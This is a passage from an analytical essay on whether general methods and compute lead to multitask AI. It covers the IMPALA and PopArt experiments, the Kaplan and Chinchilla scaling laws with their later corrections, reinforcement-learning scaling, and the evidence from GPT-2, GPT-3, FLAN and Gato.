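| Restaurant booking dialogue | 2,536 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
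| Turning questions into database queries | 56,355 | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Pronouns | 80 | 52.4 | 48.4 |

McCann and colleagues described the joint network as comparable to ten separate ones, which is fair for total points (571.7 against 586.1). But the joint network scored lower than the separate ones on seven of the ten tasks, and lost almost half the points in translation. Its largest gain was in extracting facts, where the test used kinds of facts that had not appeared in training. This suggests that training on other tasks helped the network with unfamiliar questions.

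DeepMind's experiments with games show that the results of training one agent on many tasks depend heavily on which tasks are combined. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, including mazes, laser tag and following written instructions. On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 100, with each task capped at 100, the joint agent averaged 46.5, or 49.4 with better tuning, while 30 agents each trained on one task averaged 44.5. All 30 tasks used a first-person camera and the same physics, so much of what the agent learned in one was useful in the others.

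The same team then trained one agent on 57 Atari games, which look different and follow different rules. This agent averaged 177 on the human scale, compared with 958 for specialists trained separately with the same kind of network and the same amount of play per game. A few very high scores inflate both averages. The single agent's median was 59.7, well below human level.

Hessel and colleagues found that much of the trouble came from the way the games keep score. An agent trained on all the games at once pays most attention to those with the largest rewards. During training, the average return in Crazy Climber rose above 2,500 points, while in Bowling it never passed 15. DQN's designers had dealt with a similar problem by counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, but games that award points more often still had more influence. So Hessel and colleagues tracked the mean μᵢ and spread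 σᵢ of the returns in each game i, and trained the network on

(G − μᵢ) / σᵢ

instead of the raw return G. With this method, called PopArt, the median rose from 59.7 to 110.7. When they restored the games' original points, the older agent's median was 0.3, meaning that it had learned almost nothing on at least half the games, while the PopArt agent reached 107. Hessel and colleagues believed it was the first single agent to pass the human median on all 57 games. It did not even receive a label telling it which game it was playing.

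PopArt supports both sides. Interference that had looked like a basic obstacle turned out to have a fairly simple cause. The remedy works on any collection of tasks with rewards, but someone had to find it. In a control experiment, the older agent had separate outputs for each game without rescaled returns. It did slightly worse than before, so the extra capacity alone did not help. Specialist agents, trained separately with another method, Reactor, also remained ahead with a median of 187.

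Interference also occurs in narrow systems. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) later found it within most individual games, where learning one segment could disrupt predictions about another. If narrow systems can work despite interference, then interference does not prove that broad systems cannot work.

### Whether one model costs less than many

The decathlon network clearly saved on storage, since one set of parameters replaced ten. Savings in training were harder to find. The PopArt agent processed 11.4 billion frames, the same number as 57 separate DQN agents at 200 million each. It outplayed them, but the comparison leaves out the 24 copies that DeepMind ran in parallel to tune the settings. MultiModel had a separate worker training on each of its eight tasks, for about as many steps as the single-task versions, so it probably needed roughly as much computation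 as eight separate runs.

An earlier method, *Actor-Mimic* (2015), trained one network to play eight Atari games by copying expert networks, each of which had first learned a single game. The method therefore always took more compute than training the eight experts alone.

Quality mattered at least as much as cost. MultiModel's five best guesses included the right label for 86 percent of photographs, compared with 95 percent for the best specialized system. On a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, it scored 30.5 from English to French, while the best system scored 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues expected more tuning to narrow these gaps, but a company that wanted a translation service in 2018 had good reason to build a system just for translation.

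### Accepting the lesson and expecting narrow systems

Someone who read Sutton's essay when it appeared could therefore have agreed with all of it and still expected AI systems to stay narrow. More compute would produce stronger Go programs and more accurate speech recognizers, and hand-written knowledge would matter less in each. The evidence was mixed on the separate question of whether anyone would merge them. It is still consistent to hold both views. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) accepts the bitter lesson but argues that specialized systems will remain the best.

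General methods slightly weaken the case for a long delay, even without multitask systems. AlphaZero used one learning structure for three games and DQN used one for 49, so both were exceptions to Brooks's rule that each new problem needs its own. If a new skill takes a week of computer time instead of years of research, a large collection of narrow systems could handle a wide range of tasks. But in all these cases people still chose the task, built the simulator or collected the examples, and decided what counted as success, so much of the generality came from them.

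The experiments also gave little reason to think that narrowness would last. Hessel and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty to tasks competing for a network's limited capacity, which more compute can increase. Espeholt and colleagues compared two networks on their 30 three-dimensional tasks. The larger and deeper one, with 1.6 million parameters, scored 46.5, and the smaller one, with 1.2 million, scored 37.1. These results gave little indication of how much more compute would help, because the networks for games were tiny compared with GPT-3, which would have 175 billion parameters.

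## The scaling hypothesis and the laws behind it

Sutton's lesson leaves open whether more compute would ever make a single trained system broad. The scaling hypothesis is that a simple network, trained on varied enough data, should acquire more and more abilities as it grows. Gwern described two versions in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

According to the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need only one design that works at any size and treats all its input in much the same way. As they train ever larger versions of it, more sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to lower the loss on so many kinds of data. Gwern compared this to human brains, which look much like scaled-up primate brains. The transformer, which GPT-3 uses, is one such design. Each of its layers updates the network's representation of a word by mixing in information from earlier words. The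 network learns which earlier words to draw on, and nobody builds in grammar, arithmetic or a list of tasks.

Gwern attributed the weak version of the scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. On this view, AGI needs both enormous networks and the right algorithms, which researchers have to invent and tune piece by piece, roughly as if copying the parts of a mammal's brain. Compute helps them search for those algorithms, and they can scale up each piece once they have found it. Gwern inferred this from the outside, so it is better read as a possible position than as DeepMind's official doctrine.

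The strong version contradicts the second premise of the argument that AI systems are narrow, which is that breadth will not come from more of the same. Someone who holds the weak version can accept that premise and still doubt that AGI is far off, if the missing algorithms look findable.

Both versions go beyond the bitter lesson, and the strong one goes further. It specifies a recipe (one uniform network, diverse data, a simple training objective) and predicts that broad ability will follow from it. That recipe could fail even if Sutton is right. If large text predictors had stalled in 2021 and another learning method had overtaken them with more compute, the result would have been evidence against the strong scaling hypothesis but another example of the bitter lesson.

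### Why predicting text might require many abilities

Pretraining is the first, broad phase of training, in which a language model usually learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. A token is a word or part of a word. The loss has the same form as the one McCann and colleagues used, now averaged over all the tokens x₁ to x_T of a text:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the penalty is log 2, which is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms or 0.69 nats with natural logarithms.

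Text prediction meets two of the conditions for a multitask system. Its data cover many tasks, since the web contains translations, sums, computer code and exam answers, and the same loss applies to all of them.

Gwern followed a model through training to explain why this might lead to general ability. His numbers below, in bits per character, are illustrative and based on watching small networks learn.

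| What the model has picked up | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 256 possible bytes are equally likely | 8 |
| How common each letter and the space are | about 5 |
| Which words exist, with plurals and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur near each other | just under 3 |
| Some grammar, so that sentences begin to make sense | about 2 |
| Consistent pronouns, genres, a few human-sounding sentences | 1 to 2 |
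| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

The early gains are large because every character of text gives practice in spelling. Later gains are tiny on average. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character. Yet avoiding the error requires inferring that Janelle is probably a woman and that the pronoun refers to her.

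According to Gwern, removing the small prediction errors that remain takes most of what people would call understanding. A model makes such an error when it predicts that ice cream in a freezer will melt, treats a character who died ten sentences ago as alive, or fails to track a dozen people scheming at a dinner party. The pretraining argument is that a model would have to get nearly all such cases right to predict text as well as a person does.

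The argument needs one more step, since a network might lower its loss by memorising instead. Gwern answers that memorising stops being the better way to lower loss when the data are varied enough. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space a general procedure for addition would need. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and the web is full of sums with longer numbers. Past some point, the procedure is the more compact way to predict them all. Marcus's even-number networks were in the opposite situation, since always putting 0 in the last place never raised their loss.

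### Why Gwern had doubted it

Gwern called the pretraining argument "logically impeccable" and said that it had never convinced him. The argument is about what a nearly perfect predictor would have to know, and it gives no reason to think that anyone could train one. Theorists have designed several procedures that would solve any problem in principle but would need computers larger than the universe to run. One is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes.

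He could imagine pretraining failing similarly in several ways. Logic and common sense affect so few tokens that a model might need more text than exists to learn them. The necessary networks might be too large to build. The design might be incapable of abstraction, and then the loss would level off at too high a value no matter how much anyone spent. Or the model might keep absorbing facts indefinitely without ever learning to reason.

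The last worry is close to what happens during training. In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that a GPT model memorises a very large number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile, because facts help predict many tokens and reasoning helps only occasionally. A small model may therefore show no sign of an ability that a larger one of the same design would have.

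He had suspected from other large models that returns to size were already diminishing and that going past 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, changed his mind because its loss roughly matched the earlier trend.

### The power laws of 2020

That trend came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their team at OpenAI trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and looked for formulas that linked the loss to the scale of training. They found three:

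L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss in nats per token. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula holds only when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck, and the third also assumes that the developer has chosen the best model size for the budget.

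These are power laws, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 = 0.95, a fall of 5 percent. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Progress under these laws is steady but requires rapidly increasing amounts of compute.

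The exact shape of the network had little effect on the loss. With the number of parameters fixed, a wide transformer with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This supports the part of the scaling hypothesis that says a uniform design is enough, at least for transformers and as measured by loss.

Compute depends on the other two quantities through a simple rule,

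C ≈ 6ND,

with C now in FLOP and D counting every token the model processes. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network reads a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in total. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

GPT-3 was also a test of the scaling laws. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million parameters upwards, plus a few even smaller ones for comparison. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the power law for compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. The law had predicted the performance of a network more than a hundred times larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

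It is still an open question why cross-entropy loss falls as a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). But *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws in ordinary next-token models across the compute budgets it tested.

### How far did GPT-3 improve on GPT-2?

Gwern used a slightly different fit from the GPT-3 results,

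L = 2.57 × C^−0.048,

with C again in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C = 3,640, and 3,640^−0.048 is 0.675, so the loss is 2.57 × 0.675 = 1.73. For a model with a thousand times the compute, C = 3.64 million and the loss is 2.57 × 0.484 = 1.24, a further fall of 28 percent.

Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he appears to have mixed units. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, and he got 3.3 by computing log₂ 10, which gives the loss in bits. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would make prediction equally hard.) The 1.73 is almost certainly in nats, since Kaplan and colleagues worked in nats and their formula gives 1.76 for GPT-3's compute. In nats, GPT-2's loss was ln 10, or about 2.30, so GPT-3 lowered it by about a quarter. This estimate is rough because Gwern read the perplexity off a graph.

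He asked what another 30 percent reduction in loss might bring if halving it had brought so much. If the first reduction was only 25 percent, as the correction implies, the next thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

But the formula may not hold that far. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws contradict each other at large scales. If developers spend compute in the way the laws recommend, the amount of training data grows slowly, and eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they expected the laws to fail at or before that point. GPT-3 was already close to it, and a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute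 would use about 360 times the compute at the crossing point, so 1.24 should not be taken as a forecast.

### More data, smaller models

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most new compute on bigger networks. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. They favored size even though the loss in their formulas falls faster with data than with parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Developers followed the advice and trained several of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 on roughly 300 billion tokens each, whatever their size.

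In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They had trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the step size η, which engineers shrink gradually over a training run. The loss is lowest when η reaches its smallest value just as the data run out. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run. Stopping such a run halfway gives a worse loss than a shorter run planned from the start, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

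Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these extra losses shrink, and A and B set their overall size. The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

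The best way to spend a fixed budget follows from the formula. Since C ≈ 6ND, making the model 1 percent larger means training it on about 1 percent fewer tokens. A developer should go on trading one for the other until the gain on one side equals the loss on the other, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

If α and β are roughly equal, N and D should both grow in proportion to the square root of C.

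The published values contained an error. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. They obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The original fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. A DeepMind co-author confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Its stated uncertainty was far too small as well. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that justifying it would have taken around 600,000 training runs.

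The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a large model, while the corrected fit and the other two methods in the same paper imply about 20. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) noted that the formula gave 40 billion parameters for one compute budget, while another of DeepMind's methods, applied to a different collection of text, gave 73 billion. It attributed the difference to the text, but the faulty fit probably accounts for a good part of it.

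Chinchilla's main recommendation has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent. They repeated the analysis with three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the data. The table applies the corrected formula to both models and to one the size of GPT-3. It assumes all three were trained on DeepMind's text, so the last column isn't comparable with the 1.73 above.

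| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla, a smaller model trained with the same compute, answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. The two models also differed in the training algorithm and slightly in the mix of text, so the new balance between parameters and data may not account for all of the gain. Still, the gain was large, and the smaller model also took less compute to run.

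The episode both supports and weakens the scaling hypothesis. People had been using compute inefficiently, so there was more to gain from scale than they thought. But the first scaling laws were wrong about how best to use compute, even though they had seemed precise over many orders of magnitude.

### What happens when text runs short

Chinchilla's recipe requires about ten times as much text for a hundred times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. For comparison, OpenAI got 410 billion tokens from four years of web pages for GPT-3's training data, after filtering out most of the raw material for quality.

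If D stops growing, the formula implies a limit on how far larger networks can reduce the loss. With 300 billion tokens, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.82 + 0.13 = 1.95. Chinchilla got almost as low with 70 billion parameters because it was trained on more data. Ng's difficulty with translation was the same problem at a much smaller scale.

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and one collection of books 1.9 times during training. But the formula was fitted to runs that used less than one full pass of the data, so it does not apply to heavy repetition. Repeating a page must eventually help less, since the network can memorise it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, which is learning the quirks of the examples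 instead of the general pattern.

Better text can partly make up for having less of it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data quality is higher. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger data sets to help only if the data were high quality. Scaling therefore still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide which text is good.

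### What the loss does not reveal

A scaling law predicts average loss over all tokens, but not which tokens the model will get right, and a single ability may affect very few of them. In the table above, Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only about 0.03 nats, yet Chinchilla's exam score is more than seven points higher. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and questions about moral scenarios.

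Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as one can't tell from smooth economic growth which inventions are behind it. In early 2020, someone could have used their formulas to forecast GPT-3's loss quite accurately, but not to predict whether it would be able to translate or add, or whether such abilities would arrive suddenly.

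The scaling laws support one part of the reply, that larger models trained on more text will keep getting better at predicting it. On their own, they do not refute the claim that AI systems will stay narrow, because linking better prediction to broad ability still requires the pretraining argument or evidence from tests of particular tasks.

The laws also become less reliable the further they are extrapolated. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), reports that its models followed a straight trend from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters on several kinds of text, but that Gopher itself, at 280 billion, did noticeably worse than the trend predicted. Either Gopher was undertrained or the trend was bending. Chinchilla's success makes undertraining the likelier explanation, though Hoffmann and colleagues saw some bending in their own results too. *Predicting Large Model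 Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula fits its original data well, but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

### Compute at answer time and in reinforcement learning

The laws so far concern pretraining. A trained model also uses compute every time it answers, about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes. For Chinchilla this is 140 billion FLOP per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Training Chinchilla took as much compute as about 400 million such answers, so a model could use much more compute on a hard question and still use far less than its training did.

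A language model can do more calculation on a problem if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so if it has to answer at once, it does no more work on a difficult problem than on an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps also lets it build on what it has already written. Gwern noted in 2022 that such "inner-monologue" methods were producing striking gains and expected many more.

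Another is to try several times. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.1 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88 percent. Repeated sampling helps only if something can pick out the right attempt, such as a program that checks proofs or runs code. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which works when wrong answers are scattered. Repeated sampling is a form of search, and it improves with compute for the same reason that a chess program does.

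Developers made long reasoning much more effective by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the reasoning that led to correct ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised its model R1-Zero from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The model's answers grew longer during training without anyone requiring it. Taking the most common of 64 answers, which uses more compute at answer time but no further training, raised the score to 86.7 percent.

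Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed the effect of longer reasoning more directly in "s1: Simple test-time scaling" (2025). When their model was about to stop, they made it continue by adding the word "Wait". Its score on the same contest rose modestly, from 50 to 57 percent, with no change to its parameters.

Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different kind of curve from pretraining. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (October 2025). They measured the share of problems solved, R, and fitted

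R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has been reached, and B is the steepness of the rise. The curve is S-shaped because the share of problems solved cannot exceed 100%. With one training recipe, early results predicted the course of a 100,000-processor-hour run quite well. But different recipes had different ceilings, so more compute could not make up for a poor choice of method. This fits the weak scaling hypothesis somewhat better than the strong one. The gains may also be costly, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued.

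In 2020 Gwern imagined large pretrained models as the basis for agents that plan and learn from rewards, and in 2025 he added a note saying that this was roughly what had happened. In the dispute about narrowness, the source of the training signal matters most. Pretraining draws on nearly everything people write about, while automatic checking is easiest in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning on those subjects makes a model broader only if what it learns transfers to work that a program can't check.

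## Whether anyone predicted models that do many tasks

People who answer the narrowness argument with general methods and compute often add that GPT-3 and its successors proved Sutton, or the scaling hypothesis, right. Whether they did depends on what counts as a prediction. An idea can predict an outcome by entailing it, in which case the idea is false if the outcome never comes, or only by making it more likely. Someone who holds the idea can also predict the outcome by writing down in advance what will happen, with a date or number that others can check.

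Probability theory gives "more likely" an exact meaning. Let H be the idea and M the arrival of multitask systems. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | M) / P(not H | M) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(M | H) / P(M | not H)].

The left side is the odds on the idea after M has happened, and the first bracket is the odds before. If multitask systems were ten times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false, their arrival multiplies the odds by ten. The estimate of P(M | H) is the weak point, because people who know the outcome tend to think it was obvious. A written forecast avoids this problem because nobody can revise it afterwards.

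### GPT-2 attempts tasks that nobody listed

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before Sutton's essay. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) complained, like the skeptics, that existing systems were "narrow experts", and said they wanted "competent generalists". But they suspected that much of this narrowness came from training each system on one task with one kind of data, which would mean the data caused it more than the method did.

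The obvious remedy was to train one network on many tasks, as McCann and colleagues had done with ten. Radford and colleagues doubted that anyone could assemble enough tasks. They reasoned that when a network is learning to be general, each pair of a data set and an objective counts as a single training example. Learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and the two most ambitious projects had 10 and 17 pairs.

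Radford and colleagues proposed instead to let ordinary text supply the tasks. A narrow system estimates p(output | input), while a general one has to estimate p(output | input, task), where the task can be stated in a sentence. Web pages contain many demonstrations of tasks, such as a news story that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. A model that predicts every next word of that story has to predict the translation too. This is an early form of the pretraining argument, and they offered it only as "speculation" that a large enough model would begin to work out and perform the tasks it found in text.

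To test this, they collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models on it, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and called the largest GPT-2. They then gave the models tasks without further training. To get a summary, for example, they added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) to the end of an article.

| Task | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
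|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 55 | 89 for people |
| French to English (standard 100-point measure) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired sentences |
| Summaries (overlap with human summaries, out of 100) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random, 32.8 for the best system |
| Factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that look up documents |

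Radford and colleagues admitted that this was far from usable. Still, the translation score surprised them, because they had tried to remove every page that was not in English. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used for such a translation system. Scores also rose with model size, and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest model. A skeptic in early 2019 could fairly have replied that GPT-2 was broad only in a technical sense, since its summaries were about as good as randomly chosen sentences.

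### GPT-3 learns from its prompt

GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, so it was plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly too. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to find out. In a "few-shot" test, the prompt contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one for the model to solve.

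The table gives some of the results, in percent correct. The first two columns are for the same test, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

| Parameters | Last word, no examples | Last word, with examples | Choosing how a scene continues, with examples | Factual questions, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 33.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 9.7 |
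| 13 billion | 72.5 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 21.0 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 | 29.9 |
| Best earlier system | 68.0 | 68.0 | 85.6 | 44.5 |

Examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's score on the last-word test by about 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. GPT-2 had often failed this test by giving a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. The examples show that the answer must be one final word, and only the larger models used this information well. So larger models were better at picking up a task, as well as knowing more facts. On the other two tests in the table, systems trained specifically for the task still scored higher.

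When given examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right. To check for memorisation, OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked more like errors in calculation than in recall.

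Word puzzles gave better evidence that GPT-3 was learning from the prompt. In one, OpenAI put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. GPT-3 solved 8 percent of these without examples and 67 percent with them. People rarely write such puzzles, so GPT-3 probably had not trained on them. But it almost never unscrambled words spelled backwards, and it did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

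GPT-3 was fully a multitask system, since it did many tasks with one set of parameters. Its designers had not listed tasks for it to learn.

### Training on listed tasks comes back

A year later, researchers at Google found a use for lists of tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a language model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on text, and trained it a little more on 62 existing data sets. For each data set they wrote up to ten instructions, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Training a model on tasks phrased as instructions is called instruction tuning, and they named the resulting model FLAN.

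They tested FLAN only on kinds of task that they had left out of the tuning. To test translation, for instance, they tuned a version without any translation data sets. When neither model had examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 even when only GPT-3 had examples. Tuning on more kinds of task generally improved results on the kinds left out. Models tuned on the same data without instructions did substantially worse.

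The tuning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it in models of 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks used for tuning took up the small models' capacity, which is how Hessel and colleagues had explained part of the interference between Atari games. If that explanation is right, an experimenter with a small network in 2018 could have concluded that training on many tasks harms generality, and would have been correct about that network.

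Instruction tuning used about 246 million tokens, in 30,000 steps of 8,192. The pretraining collection had 2.49 trillion, roughly ten thousand times as many. Joint training on listed tasks became a short final stage for a model that had acquired its breadth by predicting text, though it had looked like the natural way to build a multitask system.

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a single transformer called Gato on 604 tasks, 596 of which involved controlling a game, a simulated body or a real robot arm. They turned text, images, joint positions and button presses into one sequence of tokens and trained the network to predict the words and actions. Most of the actions came from specialist agents that had each learned a task first, so Gato resembled Actor-Mimic on a far larger scale.

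On a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. In a set of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, it scored above 80 on 35 but above 90 on only three. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the human score in 44. Training on many tasks therefore seems to have lowered performance, at least in a network of 1.2 billion parameters, a size Reed and colleagues chose so that Gato could control a robot in real time.

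Evidence of transfer was mixed too. Reed and colleagues held back some tasks, then trained Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Its earlier training generally helped, but in the Atari game Boxing a network that started from random parameters did better. The team thought Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

Gato shows that joint training on hundreds of tasks can produce one broad, fairly competent system. Nobody at the time trained a Gato as large as GPT-3, so Gato leaves open whether this method can achieve as much as text prediction. Gwern later attributed the lack of a larger Gato to Google merging its two AI laboratories after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT and putting them to work on a competing language model.

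### What the two ideas implied

The bitter lesson did not imply that one model would do many tasks. AlphaZero fits the lesson, yet it used a separate network for each game. The lesson did make multitask systems somewhat more likely. If hand-written programs are always eventually outperformed by learning methods with a great deal of compute, then whatever masters language will be such a method, and people can express a huge variety of tasks in language. But this assumes that language is no exception, and Sutton was not confident of that.

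In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what had surprised him most in his career. Sutton named language models first. Their success "wasn't expected", he said, because "language seemed different". He also found it gratifying because simple general methods had won again. He was surprised by how well networks handle language, not specifically by how many tasks one network can do. Even so, if Sutton himself did not expect language models to work this well, it is hard to argue that his lesson made their success nearly certain.

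Patel also raised the problem that game-playing programs had to learn each game separately. Sutton answered that the method was completely general and that its developers had never set out to build one agent for all the games. If so, no one could have predicted from the 2019 essay whether developers would choose to build systems that do many tasks. Sutton now doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson, because they learn from so much human writing.

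The strong scaling hypothesis comes much closer to entailing multitask systems, because it predicts that broad ability will appear. However, it does not specify at what size. If GPT-3 had written smoother sentences than GPT-2 but done nothing else new, a believer could have said that the real gains would start at a trillion parameters, so GPT-3 was a weak test of the hypothesis.

GPT-3's abilities were much more likely if the argument for general methods plus compute was right than if it was wrong. Someone who thought scaling up would never produce breadth should have expected a text predictor with a hundred times as many parameters to learn more facts and write better prose, but would hardly have expected it to learn new puzzles from its prompt. Suppose that person gave such learning a 5 percent chance and a believer in scaling gave it 50 percent. GPT-3 then multiplies the odds in the believer's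 favour by ten. These numbers are invented, but I would expect any honest pair of estimates to favour the believer too.

Gwern set out the strong version of the hypothesis after seeing GPT-3, and it is easy to fit a hypothesis to facts already known. Its predictive record therefore depends on what people who held a similar view wrote before GPT-3.

### What people wrote down before 2020

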